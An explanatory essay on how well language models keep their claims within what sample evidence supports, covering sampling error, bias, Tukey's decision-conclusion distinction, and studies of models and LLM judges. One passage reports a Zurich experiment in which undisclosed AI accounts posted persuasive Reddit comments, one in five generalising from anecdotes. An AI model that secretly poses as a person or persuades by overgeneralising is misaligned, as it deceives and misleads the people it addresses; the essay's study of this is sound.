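# Do language models respect what a sample of evidence can support?

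## What a sample can and cannot support

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to reply to what people type. People ask language models for advice and give them data to analyse, often with only slight evidence to go on, such as a few customer comments, a survey that only some people answered, or a single medical trial. Statisticians have worked out in some detail what such evidence can support. A model's reply can stay within those limits, or it can claim more or less than the evidence supports.

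Suppose a company shows ten of its customers a new website design, and seven prefer it to the old one. Someone at the company gives a language model these figures and asks whether to roll out the new design to everybody.

The company wants to know about all its customers, the group statisticians call the population. The ten who saw the design are the sample. The share of the sample who liked it, 70%, is an estimate, meaning a guess at the share of the population who would like it.

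### Random error

Suppose for now that the company picked the ten customers at random, with every customer equally likely to be chosen. A second sample would include different people, and perhaps five or eight of them would prefer the new design. Random error is the difference between the estimate and the true value that comes from chance in who is picked.

The standard error measures the typical size of the sampling error. *Biostatistics as a Tool for Medical Research* defines it as the standard deviation (the spread among individual observations) divided by the square root of the sample size, and says medical papers often confuse the two. If a share p of n people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For seven of ten customers, it is √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or about 14.5 percentage points. For 700 of 1,000, it is about 1.45 points. Asking a hundred times as many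 customers makes the estimate only ten times as precise, and halving the standard error requires four times as many.

A confidence interval turns this into a range. A 95% method, applied to sample after sample, yields ranges that contain the true value 95% of the time. The textbook recipe takes the estimate and goes 1.96 standard errors to either side, which for the ten customers gives 42% to 98%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often ranges from that recipe really do contain the truth. When the true share is one half, the answer is 89% of the time for samples of ten and still only 92% for samples of forty. For samples of forty or fewer they recommend the Wilson interval or a close relative, the Jeffreys interval. If x of n people say yes, p is x/n and z is 1.96, the Wilson interval is

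(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] × √(p(1 − p) + z²/4n)

The first term, the centre of the range, is the sample's percentage after adding about two imaginary customers to each side. This pulls the percentage towards an even split in a small sample and barely changes it in a large one. For seven of ten, the formula gives 64.5% plus or minus 24.8 points, or about 40% to 89%. The Jeffreys interval is nearly the same, at 39% to 91%. For 700 of 1,000, the formula gives about 67% to 73%.

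So the ten customers' answers are compatible with a design that nine in ten people like and also with one that most people dislike. If customers had no preference and each named a design as if by tossing a coin, ten of them would give the new one seven or more votes 17% of the time (176 of the 1,024 possible outcomes). A thousand such customers would practically never give it 700 or more.

Both numbers are easy to misread. The 17% is the chance of such a result if customers are indifferent, not the chance that they are indifferent. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true value over a long run of studies, and that any one interval either contains it or doesn't. The 95% is also not the chance that the next survey's estimate will fall inside this interval;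 under ideal conditions, with two studies of equal precision, the second estimate falls inside the first study's 95% interval only 83% of the time. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of experiments on how readers understand such figures, reports that a high proportion of readers overstate how certain it is that an interval contains the true value.

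Seven of ten and 700 of 1,000 give the same estimate, but the estimate from the larger sample takes more contrary evidence to overturn. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the current prediction the content of a belief and define the belief's weight as the number of new observations it is worth. Their reference point is an observer who at first treats every possible share as equally likely. After x yeses in n answers, this observer puts the chance of another yes at (x + 1)/(n + 2). After seven of ten, that is 67%. If the next three customers all prefer the old design, it drops to 53%. After 700 of 1,000, the same three customers leave it at 70%. People tend to neglect this difference, a failing psychologists call insensitivity to sample size.

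### Volunteers

All of this arithmetic depends on the sample being drawn at random. *Confidence intervals*, a guide for medical doctors, points out that the concept of sampling error assumes an ideally random sample, which differs from the truth only by chance.

Now suppose all the customers were volunteers. The company emails 20,000 people, exactly half of whom would prefer the new design. Those who prefer it are more eager to reply, and 7% of them do, compared with 3% of the rest. The company gets 700 votes for the new design and 300 for the old one. The formula still gives a range of 67% to 73%, even though the true share is 50%.

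This is sampling bias, the error that arises when some members of the population were more likely than others to end up in the sample. More data of the same kind does not remove it. If the company emails 200,000 people and the same shares reply, it will have 7,000 votes out of 10,000 and an interval from 69% to 71%, which is narrower than before but still centered on the same wrong estimate. The bias cannot be detected from the figures 700 and 1,000 alone. Detecting it requires knowing how the customers came to answer, which a language model that has only the counts can learn only by asking.

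### Strength, scope and certainty

A claim can fit its evidence or not in three respects, which are strength, scope and certainty. Strength is how much the claim asserts. Saying that the new design will raise sales is a stronger claim than saying that customers prefer it by a wide margin, which is stronger than saying that it has a slight lead. Scope is the people, conditions and times the claim covers. Certainty is how sure the speaker sounds, whether they express it in numbers or in words. Overreach means going beyond the evidence in any of these respects, and underclaiming means stopping short of what the evidence supports.

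In the earlier example of ten customers drawn by lot, a model might reply, "Your customers strongly prefer the new design, so roll it out." This claim is too strong, because the interval reaches down to 40%, and too certain, because it expresses no doubt. Its scope is more defensible, because the ten were chosen at random from the company's customers, but a claim about people who are not yet customers, or about next year, would need further evidence.

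If seven of ten people like the design, that is strong evidence against the idea that only a fifth of customers like it, and it makes a majority in favour more likely. So the careful-sounding reply "Ten people are too few to tell you anything. Commission a proper study first" is also wrong.

A good reply would be something like, "Seven of the ten customers preferred the new design, but with so few answers the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. If you can switch back easily, you could go ahead and watch what happens. If the change is expensive, I'd first ask a hundred more customers, chosen at random." If those hundred split the same way, the interval would shrink to between 60% and 78%, and it would be hard to doubt that a majority favours the new design.

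The right wording depends on the sample. If 700 of 1,000 randomly chosen customers prefer the new design, "most of your customers prefer the new design" is correct, and a warning about sample size would underclaim. If the 1,000 were volunteers, the claim should be that about 70% of those who chose to answer prefer the new design, since customers who didn't answer may differ. A model that adds the same hedge, such as "the results suggest", in all three cases will look prudent in one of them by accident. One good reply is therefore weak evidence that a model takes the sample into account. A test has to vary the evidence and check whether the reply changes to match.

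### Advice and assertion

The company asked what to do, and advice should be judged by a different standard from a statement of fact. The American statistician John Tukey distinguished decisions from conclusions in a 1955 talk, which Lakens (2022) summarises in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions*. For Tukey, to decide is to "act for the present as if" something were true, while considering what happens if it isn't. People can do this even when they are very uncertain, and can act on two incompatible assumptions at once, as when someone buys a train ticket for a holiday in three months and also life insurance in case they die tomorrow. A conclusion is a statement to accept "unless and until unusually strong evidence to the contrary arises". People reach conclusions without regard to the consequences, and others then build on them, so conclusions must have a low error rate.

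The ten customers are poor grounds for a conclusion. They may be perfectly good grounds for a decision. The observer who began by treating every share as equally likely would, after seven of ten, put the probability that most customers prefer the new design at 89%. If a right choice gains the company as much as a wrong one loses, rolling it out is a good bet, and it remains one until the loss is nearly eight times the gain. (With volunteers the 89% means nothing, and the bet needs some other support.)

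*Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) applies this reasoning to A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions on random groups of customers and then gives one version to everyone else. The usual significance test guards against declaring a difference where none exists, but that mistake costs nothing if the two versions earn the same and switching is free. Even a small test will usually pick the better version when the difference is large, and picking the worse one loses little when the difference is small. A longer test also loses money because half of the people in it get the inferior version while it runs. The most profitable sample size grows only with the square root of the number of customers. In the paper's three applications (website design, display advertising and catalogues), it is substantially smaller than the size required by conventional statistics. If the groups are equal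 in size and neither version was favoured beforehand, the company should simply choose the version that did better in the test.

The result holds where profit is the only stake and deployment is free. For a drug that might injure people, unlike a website, the risk of harm soon erases the eightfold margin, and the same calculation would lead a doctor to wait.

Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, accepts Tukey's distinction between conclusions and decisions as a description but doubts that it is clean enough to tell the two apart in statistical practice. Lakens concedes that researchers constantly build on findings that nobody has established to Tukey's standard. A model's reply often combines the two, as in "Roll it out, your customers prefer it." Ten answers may be enough to justify the roll-out, but they cannot establish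 the preference, which the company may repeat to investors as fact long after the website has changed again. A model can recommend the roll-out and still report the preference as uncertain, so graders need to assess the recommendation and the factual claim separately.

### How researchers test models

Researchers must know what the evidence supports before they can judge whether a reply respects it. They can find this out in several ways, each with its own weakness.

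Puzzles are small invented problems whose answer follows from the rules of probability, which makes them a more exact test than any on real data. Li and colleagues gave nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the results of 64 coin tosses, either written out one by one or as totals, then added new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. For an ideal observer, the first 64 tosses would count as 64 observations in either form. For the models, they counted as 20 to 53 observations when written out and 9 to 151 when given as totals, and the largest model came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a reasoning step first wrote the totals into the text, the tosses counted as 58 to 67 observations in both forms.

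One drawback of coin puzzles is that they are unlike ordinary use, since few people consult a model about coins. Another is that familiar puzzles may already be in the text from which the model learned. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), raises this problem with reused items. A model may then recite a solution that it could not apply elsewhere. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, gives some support to this concern, reporting that models differ much less in the concepts they invoke than in how reliably they apply them.

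Datasets with known answers make the test more realistic. For *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) assembled files from investigations of accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. The model requests evidence piece by piece, then either names a cause or leaves the case open. In the accident and defect cases, the right answer comes from the official report, and it is often that investigators could not determine the cause.

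A model can score well on this test for the wrong reason. American aviation and vehicle-defect investigations in this collection mostly end without a cause, while the transport and chemical-safety boards mostly find one. A rule that considers only which body ran the investigation scores 83.0 on 64 test cases, where always giving the same verdict scores 50. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 79.3. Bi and colleagues therefore also compared two versions of each case, one without the items that supported the conclusion and one without an equal number of other items. Gemini still closed 93% of the cases when the supporting items were removed, against 100% when other items were removed. This test covered only 23 cases, but it is more informative because only the evidence differs between the two versions. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) uses the same approach throughout, keeping the question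 and the right answer fixed while varying which parts of the evidence the model sees.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), a model reads the outcomes of up to sixteen earlier experiments and estimates the probability that a hypothesis is true. The benchmark also records whether direct evidence supported the hypothesis. But a hypothesis can be true even if those experiments gave little reason to believe it, and a model that confidently called it true would be right while claiming more than the sample supports. Comparing a model's estimates with the known answers can therefore reveal overconfidence across many cases, but it shows little about whether any single estimate was justified.

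Comparing models with experts supplies the missing judgement directly, since an expert can say what a given body of evidence warrants. But experts disagree. When pairs of specialists working for Bean and colleagues classified the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts are also expensive, which keeps the samples small. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared language models with one legal expert on 30 documents, and its confidence intervals showed that the agreement scores were unreliable.

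Researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' replies against a list of criteria. It is cheap and fast, and *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) cites work in which automated judges gave a steadier consensus than individual human raters. But the score depends on the judge. Bi and colleagues asked judges whether each answer presented "as established what the evidence only suggests". OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found this fault in 91% of Gemini's answers, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 55% of the same answers. For a small model that Bi and colleagues had trained to be more cautious, the figures were 35% and 11%. The judges agreed about which model overstated more often, but not about how often. A percentage from a single judge is therefore weak evidence, and a ranking that several judges agree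 on is more reliable.

A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but markedly favoured answers in a particular position. Better judges have less of this bias, but they still have some. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. The same study found that using a jury of judges doesn't reliably help, because their errors are not independent. Of the 49 health studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), only 13 tested their judge for bias.

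The questions in any test are a sample of all the questions that could have been asked. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took their items only from readily available data, and another 27.0% did so in part. They also found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Uncertainty is large at the sample sizes common in this field. If a model gets half of 64 cases right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 38% to 62%, even if the cases were drawn at random.

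## Conclusions from small samples

*Belief in the Law of Small Numbers*, a 1971 article by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, argues that people, including scientists, trust small samples far too much because they assume that ten or twenty observations will resemble the population in all important respects. The title plays on the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of a random sample approaches the population's average as the sample grows.

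Their evidence came from a questionnaire that 84 people filled in at two meetings of professional psychologists. One question described an experiment on 20 subjects that had confirmed a theory with z = 2.23, meaning the effect was 2.23 standard errors from zero. It asked how likely a repeat with 10 new subjects was to reach statistical significance on its own. The median answer was 85%, and only 9 of the 84 people answered between 40% and 60%. A reasonable answer is about 48%. Halving the sample makes the standard error √2 times as large, so if the true effect is exactly as big as the first experiment suggested, the repeat should on average give z = 2.23/√2, or 1.58. That is below the 1.645 required by the test in the question, so the repeat is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

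People who expect small samples to agree with each other will also misread disagreement. Another question described a study of 15 subjects that gave t = 2.46 (t is a statistic similar to z). A second investigator then repeated the study with 15 more subjects. Most respondents said that a second result of t = 1.70 in the same direction would be a failure to replicate. But pooling the two sets of data gives a t of about 3, which is stronger evidence for the effect than the first study alone.

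### The hospital problem

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known puzzle about small samples involves two hospitals. About 45 babies are born each day in the larger one and about 15 in the smaller one. Half of all babies are boys, but the share varies from day to day. For a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of the babies were boys. Which hospital records more such days, or do they record about the same number?

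The smaller hospital has more days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys. With 15 births, more than 60% means at least ten boys. Of the 32,768 equally likely sequences of 15 boys and girls, 4,944 contain ten or more boys, so this happens on 15% of days. With 45 births, it takes at least 28 boys, which happens on about 7% of days. That is roughly 55 days a year at the smaller hospital and 25 at the larger. The standard error is 12.9 percentage points for 15 births and 7.5 for 45, so a day with 60% boys is well within the ordinary range for the smaller hospital but rather unusual for the larger one.

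Of the 95 students who answered, 53 said the hospitals would record about the same number of days, 21 chose the smaller hospital, and 21 chose the larger.

Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer replied in *Intuitions about Sample Size* (1997) that people understand sample size better than the hospital problem suggests. They reviewed earlier experiments, which had disagreed about whether people attend to sample size, and argued that much of the conflict came from two different kinds of question. If people have to say whether a survey of 100 or of 1,000 is likely to be nearer the truth, they usually pick the larger. The hospital problem is harder because it requires them to imagine 365 samples, each reduced to one percentage, and compare how widely those percentages vary. On this view, most people know that bigger samples are more accurate but do not work out what that implies for a collection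 of samples.

The harder form comes up in practice, because every league table is a collection of samples. Howard Wainer's *The Most Dangerous Equation* (2007), whose title refers to the formula for the standard error, gives an example. American foundations had spent heavily on creating small schools, partly because small schools were so common among the best performers. Wainer looked at the test scores of fifth-grade pupils in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 schools with the highest scores were among the 50 smallest in the state, where chance alone would put one or two. But so were nine of the 50 schools with the lowest scores. A few gifted or struggling children can change a small school's average a lot, so small schools are overrepresented at both ends of the ranking whether or not their size helps pupils. A language model could make the same mistake as the foundations when someone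 gives it a table of shop branches sorted by customer rating and asks what the best ones have in common.

### Models and the textbook questions

In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) gave the hospital problem to OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. Both wrongly chose the larger hospital, explaining that it had a larger sample to draw from. OpenAI's newer GPT-4 correctly chose the smaller one. Talboy and Fuller liken the errors to those of human reasoners, though people who get the problem wrong typically say that the hospitals will be about the same. The prompt also told the models to imagine being a human without reference materials and to answer without qualifiers, so the test did not show the models at their most careful.

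In a later, larger experiment, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put sixteen questions from the psychological literature to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, asking each model each question 100 times. Three of the questions are about sample size. One is the hospital problem. In another, 25 young men register at post office A each day and 100 at post office B. The model has to say which office will have more days on which the men's average height is six feet or more, when the national average is five feet nine. In the third, a small urn holds 10 beads and a large one holds 100, with the same percentage of red beads in each. Someone draws a bead, notes its colour and puts it back, nine times with the small urn or fifteen times with the large one. The model has to say which urn gives the better chance of guessing the majority colour correctly.

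The table gives the percentage of correct replies from the four largest of the newer models.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Post offices | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Urns | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4 failed the urn question every time, in the same way people do. Each bead goes back before the next draw, so only the number of draws matters, not the size of the urn. If 60% of the beads are red, nine draws show a red majority 73% of the time and fifteen draws 79% of the time. But nine draws from ten beads sounds like nearly the whole urn, while fifteen from a hundred sounds like a small part of it. The same mistake leads people to dismiss a random poll of 1,000 voters because the country has millions.

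Llama's failure on the post office problem is not clear-cut. The expected answer is office A, because smaller groups have more variable averages. But the heights of young men have a standard deviation of about three inches, so the standard error for 25 of them is 0.6 inches, and an average of six feet would be five standard errors above the expected average. If the men arrive at random, the expected number of such days in a thousand years is less than one at either office. A respondent could therefore reasonably answer that there is no reason to expect a difference. The hospital problem is a fairer test because the difference there is about thirty days a year.

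Seven of Bini and colleagues' other questions also concern beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly correct replies on all ten belief questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight, and Llama 3 70B on five. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. Across the four model families, large versions were about 24 percentage points more likely than small ones to reply correctly, and newer generations were about 41 points more likely than older ones. On questions of preference, such as attitudes to gambling, the larger models were more like people and further from the economists' standard of rationality. Telling the models to think like a rational investor raised the share of correct replies to belief questions by only about 3 points.

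In a task closer to real work, Bini and colleagues also showed models a chart with 40 past values of a random series and asked for the next ones. In such a series, each value partly carries over into the next, and the fraction that carries over is called persistence. When persistence is zero, the latest value doesn't help predict the next one, and the best forecast is the long-run average. The small models gave too much weight to the latest value, forecasting as though persistence were higher than it was, particularly when it was low. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true persistence when forecasting one step ahead but made the same error as the small models at five steps. Telling them what type of process had generated the series made their one-step forecasts worse.

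All these models are now old, and later ones are much stronger at mathematics. A current leading model would very likely solve the hospital problem as Tversky and Kahneman worded it. That alone would be weak evidence that the model takes sample size into account, since the problem and its solution have been in psychology textbooks for fifty years.

### Reasoning or recall

One way to tell reasoning from recall is to change details of a puzzle that should not matter. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, did this for several famous puzzles with nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They call it token bias when a change of wording that leaves the logic alone shifts a model's answers in a predictable direction. (Tokens are the pieces of words that a model processes.)

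Tversky and Kahneman's well-known Linda problem describes a bright, outspoken former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. Many people say Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Jiang and colleagues gave language models 500 new problems of this kind, each with the Linda problem as a worked example. When they changed Linda's name to Bob in the example and ran the same problems again, every model's accuracy dropped.

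The statistical test compares the two versions pair by pair. Pairs in which the model gets both right or both wrong carry no information about the effect of the name. If the name is irrelevant, the remaining pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses, between those where the model gets only the Linda version right and those where it gets only the Bob version right. Suppose there are 60 Linda-only pairs and 30 Bob-only pairs. The difference divided by the square root of the total is 30/√90, or 3.2 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

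Other changes had similar effects. GPT-4 and Claude did significantly worse on a puzzle about finding the fastest of twenty-five horses in as few races as possible when the horses were replaced with another animal. When a problem mentioned a celebrity, accuracy rose after Jiang and colleagues replaced the celebrity's name with an ordinary one. Most models also did worse on a classic type of logic problem when "some" was changed to "a subset of".

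Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly matching surface patterns rather than reasoning. Their data support the weaker conclusion that the familiar name helped, since the success rate was lower with the name Bob. A model can benefit from a familiar name and still do some reasoning, just as a student can benefit from recognising a type of exam question and still have to reason about the answer. The experiments also did not include a sample-size problem.

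The table above gives a little evidence on this question. The hospital problem is more famous than the urn problem, and GPT-4 always solved the hospital problem and never the urn problem, as we would expect if it were relying on recall. But Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved both, and Llama failed the post office problem and solved the urn problem, so fame cannot fully explain the results.

A better test would keep the familiar story but reverse the answer, by asking which hospital records more days on which between 40% and 60% of babies are boys. The correct answer is then the larger hospital, where this happens on 86% of days, compared with 70% at the smaller one. This would distinguish a model that understands why small samples vary more from one that has only learned to reply "the smaller hospital".

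### Sample size when nobody asks about it

In every test so far, the question is about sample size. But the person with seven satisfied customers out of ten asks whether to launch the design, so the model has to raise the small sample size unprompted.

*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) is closer to this situation. California's Racial Justice Act lets defendants challenge a conviction or sentence with statistics that show racial disparities. Komarla runs a free service in which ordinary software calculates such statistics from 95,000 prison records, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then writes a report on them for the lawyer. The model receives the estimates, confidence intervals, p-values and number of people in each group. People with university training in statistics graded 30 reports on a scale from 0 to 1, and so did GPT-5-mini itself.

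The reports received their lowest grades for their treatment of sample size, averaging around 0.6 from the human graders and 0.5 from the judge. The corresponding averages were 0.84 and 0.89 for explaining p-values, and about 0.8 from both for explaining confidence intervals. According to Komarla, the reports often stated how many people were in each group but did not explain how small numbers affected the reliability of the estimate.

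One of the comparisons shows what is at stake. It concerns drug crimes among Black and White prisoners, and the measure is an odds ratio, the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. The estimate was 0.48, so the odds for Black prisoners were about half those for White prisoners. But the 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 2.38, from less than a tenth of the odds to more than double. The width of such an interval depends on four counts, namely how many people in each group had the outcome and how many did not. In the usual formula the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is

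√(1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D)

where A, B, C and D are the four counts. A small count has a large reciprocal, so the smallest of the four matters most. If the service used this formula, an interval as wide as this one requires at least one count of five or fewer. A few people more or less would have moved the estimate a long way, however many thousands of records the service holds. A lawyer who sees only "0.48" and a reference to 95,000 records could easily miss that.

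The low grades may exaggerate the problem, however. A confidence interval already reflects the sample size, so a report that explains the interval well gives the lawyer most of what the counts imply. Reports were also graded on whether they commented on the balance between groups, with a 60–40 split as the rule of thumb, and a report could lose marks for that without misleading anyone. But the prompt also helped the model by supplying the sample sizes and asking for limitations in the data, which is more of a reminder than most people would give. Komarla tested only GPT-5-mini, which is a small model. The result is decent evidence that a model can be given the counts and asked for caveats, and still fail to point out what those counts imply.

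Language models also argue from anecdotes, at least when their task is to persuade. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Moderators released the comments after the experiment came to light. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them and found the law of small numbers in 313, or 20.4%. This count includes only comments that moved from a few cases to a claim about people or events in general, so it leaves out personal stories that made no such claim.

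With so many comments, random error is small, and the interval is 18% to 23%. Another language model, Llama 3.3, labelled the comments, which could introduce errors, although its labels for this category agreed with those of two human checkers 90% and 98% of the time. The way the comments were selected is a bigger concern. For each one, the Zurich system generated sixteen candidates and posted the one that an LLM judge picked as the winner, which may well favour anecdotes because they persuade. Jaidka and Ahmed also do not report how often human commenters on the forum do the same thing. The rate of one in five therefore applies to comments that models wrote and a judge selected to win arguments, and cannot be used as an estimate for ordinary advice.

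### When a few examples are enough

Someone who has learned to distrust small samples may come to distrust them too much. How much a few observations can establish depends on what the competing explanations predict. Suppose a computer program produces numbers between 1 and 100 by some hidden rule, and the first three are 2, 16 and 4. All three are both even numbers and powers of two, but the range contains 50 even numbers and only 7 powers of two. A program that picks even numbers at random would be very unlikely to produce three powers of two in a row, so these three numbers strongly favor powers of two over even numbers.

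If a rule allows k numbers and the program picks among them at random, any particular sequence of n numbers has a probability of 1/kⁿ. Here "even numbers" allows 50 numbers and "powers of two" allows 7, so one example that fits both rules is 50/7, or about 7, times as probable under "powers of two". After three such examples the factor is (50/7)³, or about 364. Three observations are therefore enough to make the narrow rule much more probable, unless there was a strong reason beforehand to favour the broad one.

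Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, gave five models this task, using 146 sets of one to four numbers for which human answers were available. The model saw a set and had to say whether the program would also produce some other number. As the sets grew, people's answers fitted the narrowest rule more closely, but the models' answers mostly did not. Llama 3 8B said yes to 85% of the numbers it was asked about, while the majority human answer was yes for 24%. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples. Results were similar in a second version with cities, where {Austin, Dallas, Houston} should suggest Texas rather than the whole United States.

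The models generalized too broadly. They kept accepting almost any number after the examples had made a narrower rule far more likely. A model that made the same error with customer complaints might see four complaints, all about one delivery firm, and conclude that customers are unhappy with deliveries in general.

GPT-4o could identify even numbers, primes and powers of two almost without error when asked directly, so it had the knowledge the number game required. Its answers closely followed the human pattern when Padmanabhan and colleagues listed each number's properties in the prompt. Two worked examples that justified each answer with a rule also helped. In the coin-toss experiments of Li and colleagues, models also weighed 64 tosses more accurately after a reasoning step had stated the totals. In both studies, models handled the evidence better when the text included the relevant facts.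 Current models usually write out some reasoning before they reply, so they may do better at the number game than these five did with immediate yes-or-no answers.

The argument from coincidence also depends on how the examples were selected. If someone chose 2, 16 and 4 because they were the first even numbers that came to mind, the factor of 364 no longer holds. Likewise, four complaints about one delivery firm mean little if the company asked only that firm's customers.

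### Small samples in the tests themselves

Tests of language models are samples of questions, often small ones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that tests have become smaller as they have become harder, because difficult questions with reliable answers are expensive to write. Their examples include one test with 15 problems from a mathematics competition and another with 75 machine-learning contests. FrontierMath has about 300 research-level problems in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three.

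When researchers report error bars for such tests, they usually extend them 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this method for large samples. But if a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width and wrongly implies that the model never errs. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 84% to 100%.

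Bowyer and colleagues checked the recipe more generally by simulating tests of models whose true accuracy they had set. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, though the improvement at 100 questions is modest. The bigger problem is that a small test can show little even with the right formula. If a model solves 12 of 15 competition problems, the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 55% to 93%, so the model could be mediocre or excellent.

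Those formulas assume that the questions are independent, which is often false. Some tests generate many versions of one problem by changing names and numbers in a template, and a model that can solve one version can usually solve the rest. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with a small mathematics model and a set of school problems. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws of problems. When they came from 10 templates with 10 versions each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. An ordinary 95% interval, which ignores the templates, contained the true score 99% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second.

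Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If there are m questions from each source, the variance of the score grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between questions from the same source. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any others and 1 if the model always gets all of them right or all of them wrong. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates. With ten versions of each, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7, so the 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. The effect is milder where the questions have less in common. In SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software, ρ is about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two software projects are worth about 26 tasks chosen at random.

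A small test can also be more accurate than its size suggests if its questions are well chosen. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) selected 100 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with more than 10,000, so that the result on each would predict the results on many others. Scores on the 100 differed from scores on the full test by less than 2 percentage points on average. With 100 random questions, the average error for a model that gets 70% right would be nearly 4 points. But the selection relies on patterns in how earlier models answered, and *tinyBenchmarks* warns that it can fail for an unusual model, such as one that specialises in a single field. The 100 questions also predict only the score on MMLU, which is itself a sample of the questions people might ask.

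Qiu's formula also applies to the experiments on the hospital problem. Bini and colleagues ran each question 100 times, and nearly every figure in the table is 0 or 100. Repetitions of a question agreed almost perfectly, so ρ is close to 1, and 100 runs contain little more information than one. The runs show that GPT-4 could answer this wording of the hospital problem, but the only evidence on whether it understood sample size in general is that it got two questions out of three right. Even if the three had been chosen at random from all possible questions on sample size, the Wilson interval would run from 21% to 94%. Bini and colleagues did allow for repetition when they compared large models with small ones, by treating all replies to the same question as a cluster. But there were only ten belief questions, and Qiu notes that this kind of correction tends to understate the uncertainty when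 there are few clusters.

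## Conclusions from unrepresentative samples

In the first section's example, the customers who volunteered for the company's survey voted 700 to 300 for the new design, although its customers as a whole were evenly split. This kind of self-selection is fairly easy to spot for anyone who knows how the survey worked.

Non-response can also make a survey unrepresentative, even if the people surveyed were chosen at random. Suppose a pollster picks 2,000 of a website's customers at random to ask what they think of it, but only 300 answer. The result describes customers who answer pollsters. How much this matters depends on whether the reasons for not answering are related to opinions of the website. If the other 1,700 were busy, and busy people like the website as much as everyone else does, the 300 are as good as a random sample of 300. If they didn't answer because they had stopped using the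 website, the survey has missed the customers who dislike it most.

### Survivors and patients

Survivorship bias arises when the data cover only the cases that lasted. Suppose 100 restaurants open in a city, and half of them borrow heavily. Of the 50 heavy borrowers, 10 thrive and 40 close. Of the other 50, 5 thrive, 35 get by and 10 close. In a later survey of the restaurants still open, all 10 heavy borrowers are thriving, compared with 5 of the 40 others, so heavy borrowing appears to lead to success. Among all 100 restaurants, however, heavy borrowers were more likely to thrive (20% against 10%) but also far more likely to close (80% against 20%). A language model given only the table of open restaurants cannot calculate these rates from it.

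*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) warns that survivorship bias inflates language models' results on financial tasks, because the data often leave out companies that failed or left the stock exchange. Even a model that picked shares at random from such data would avoid every bankruptcy.

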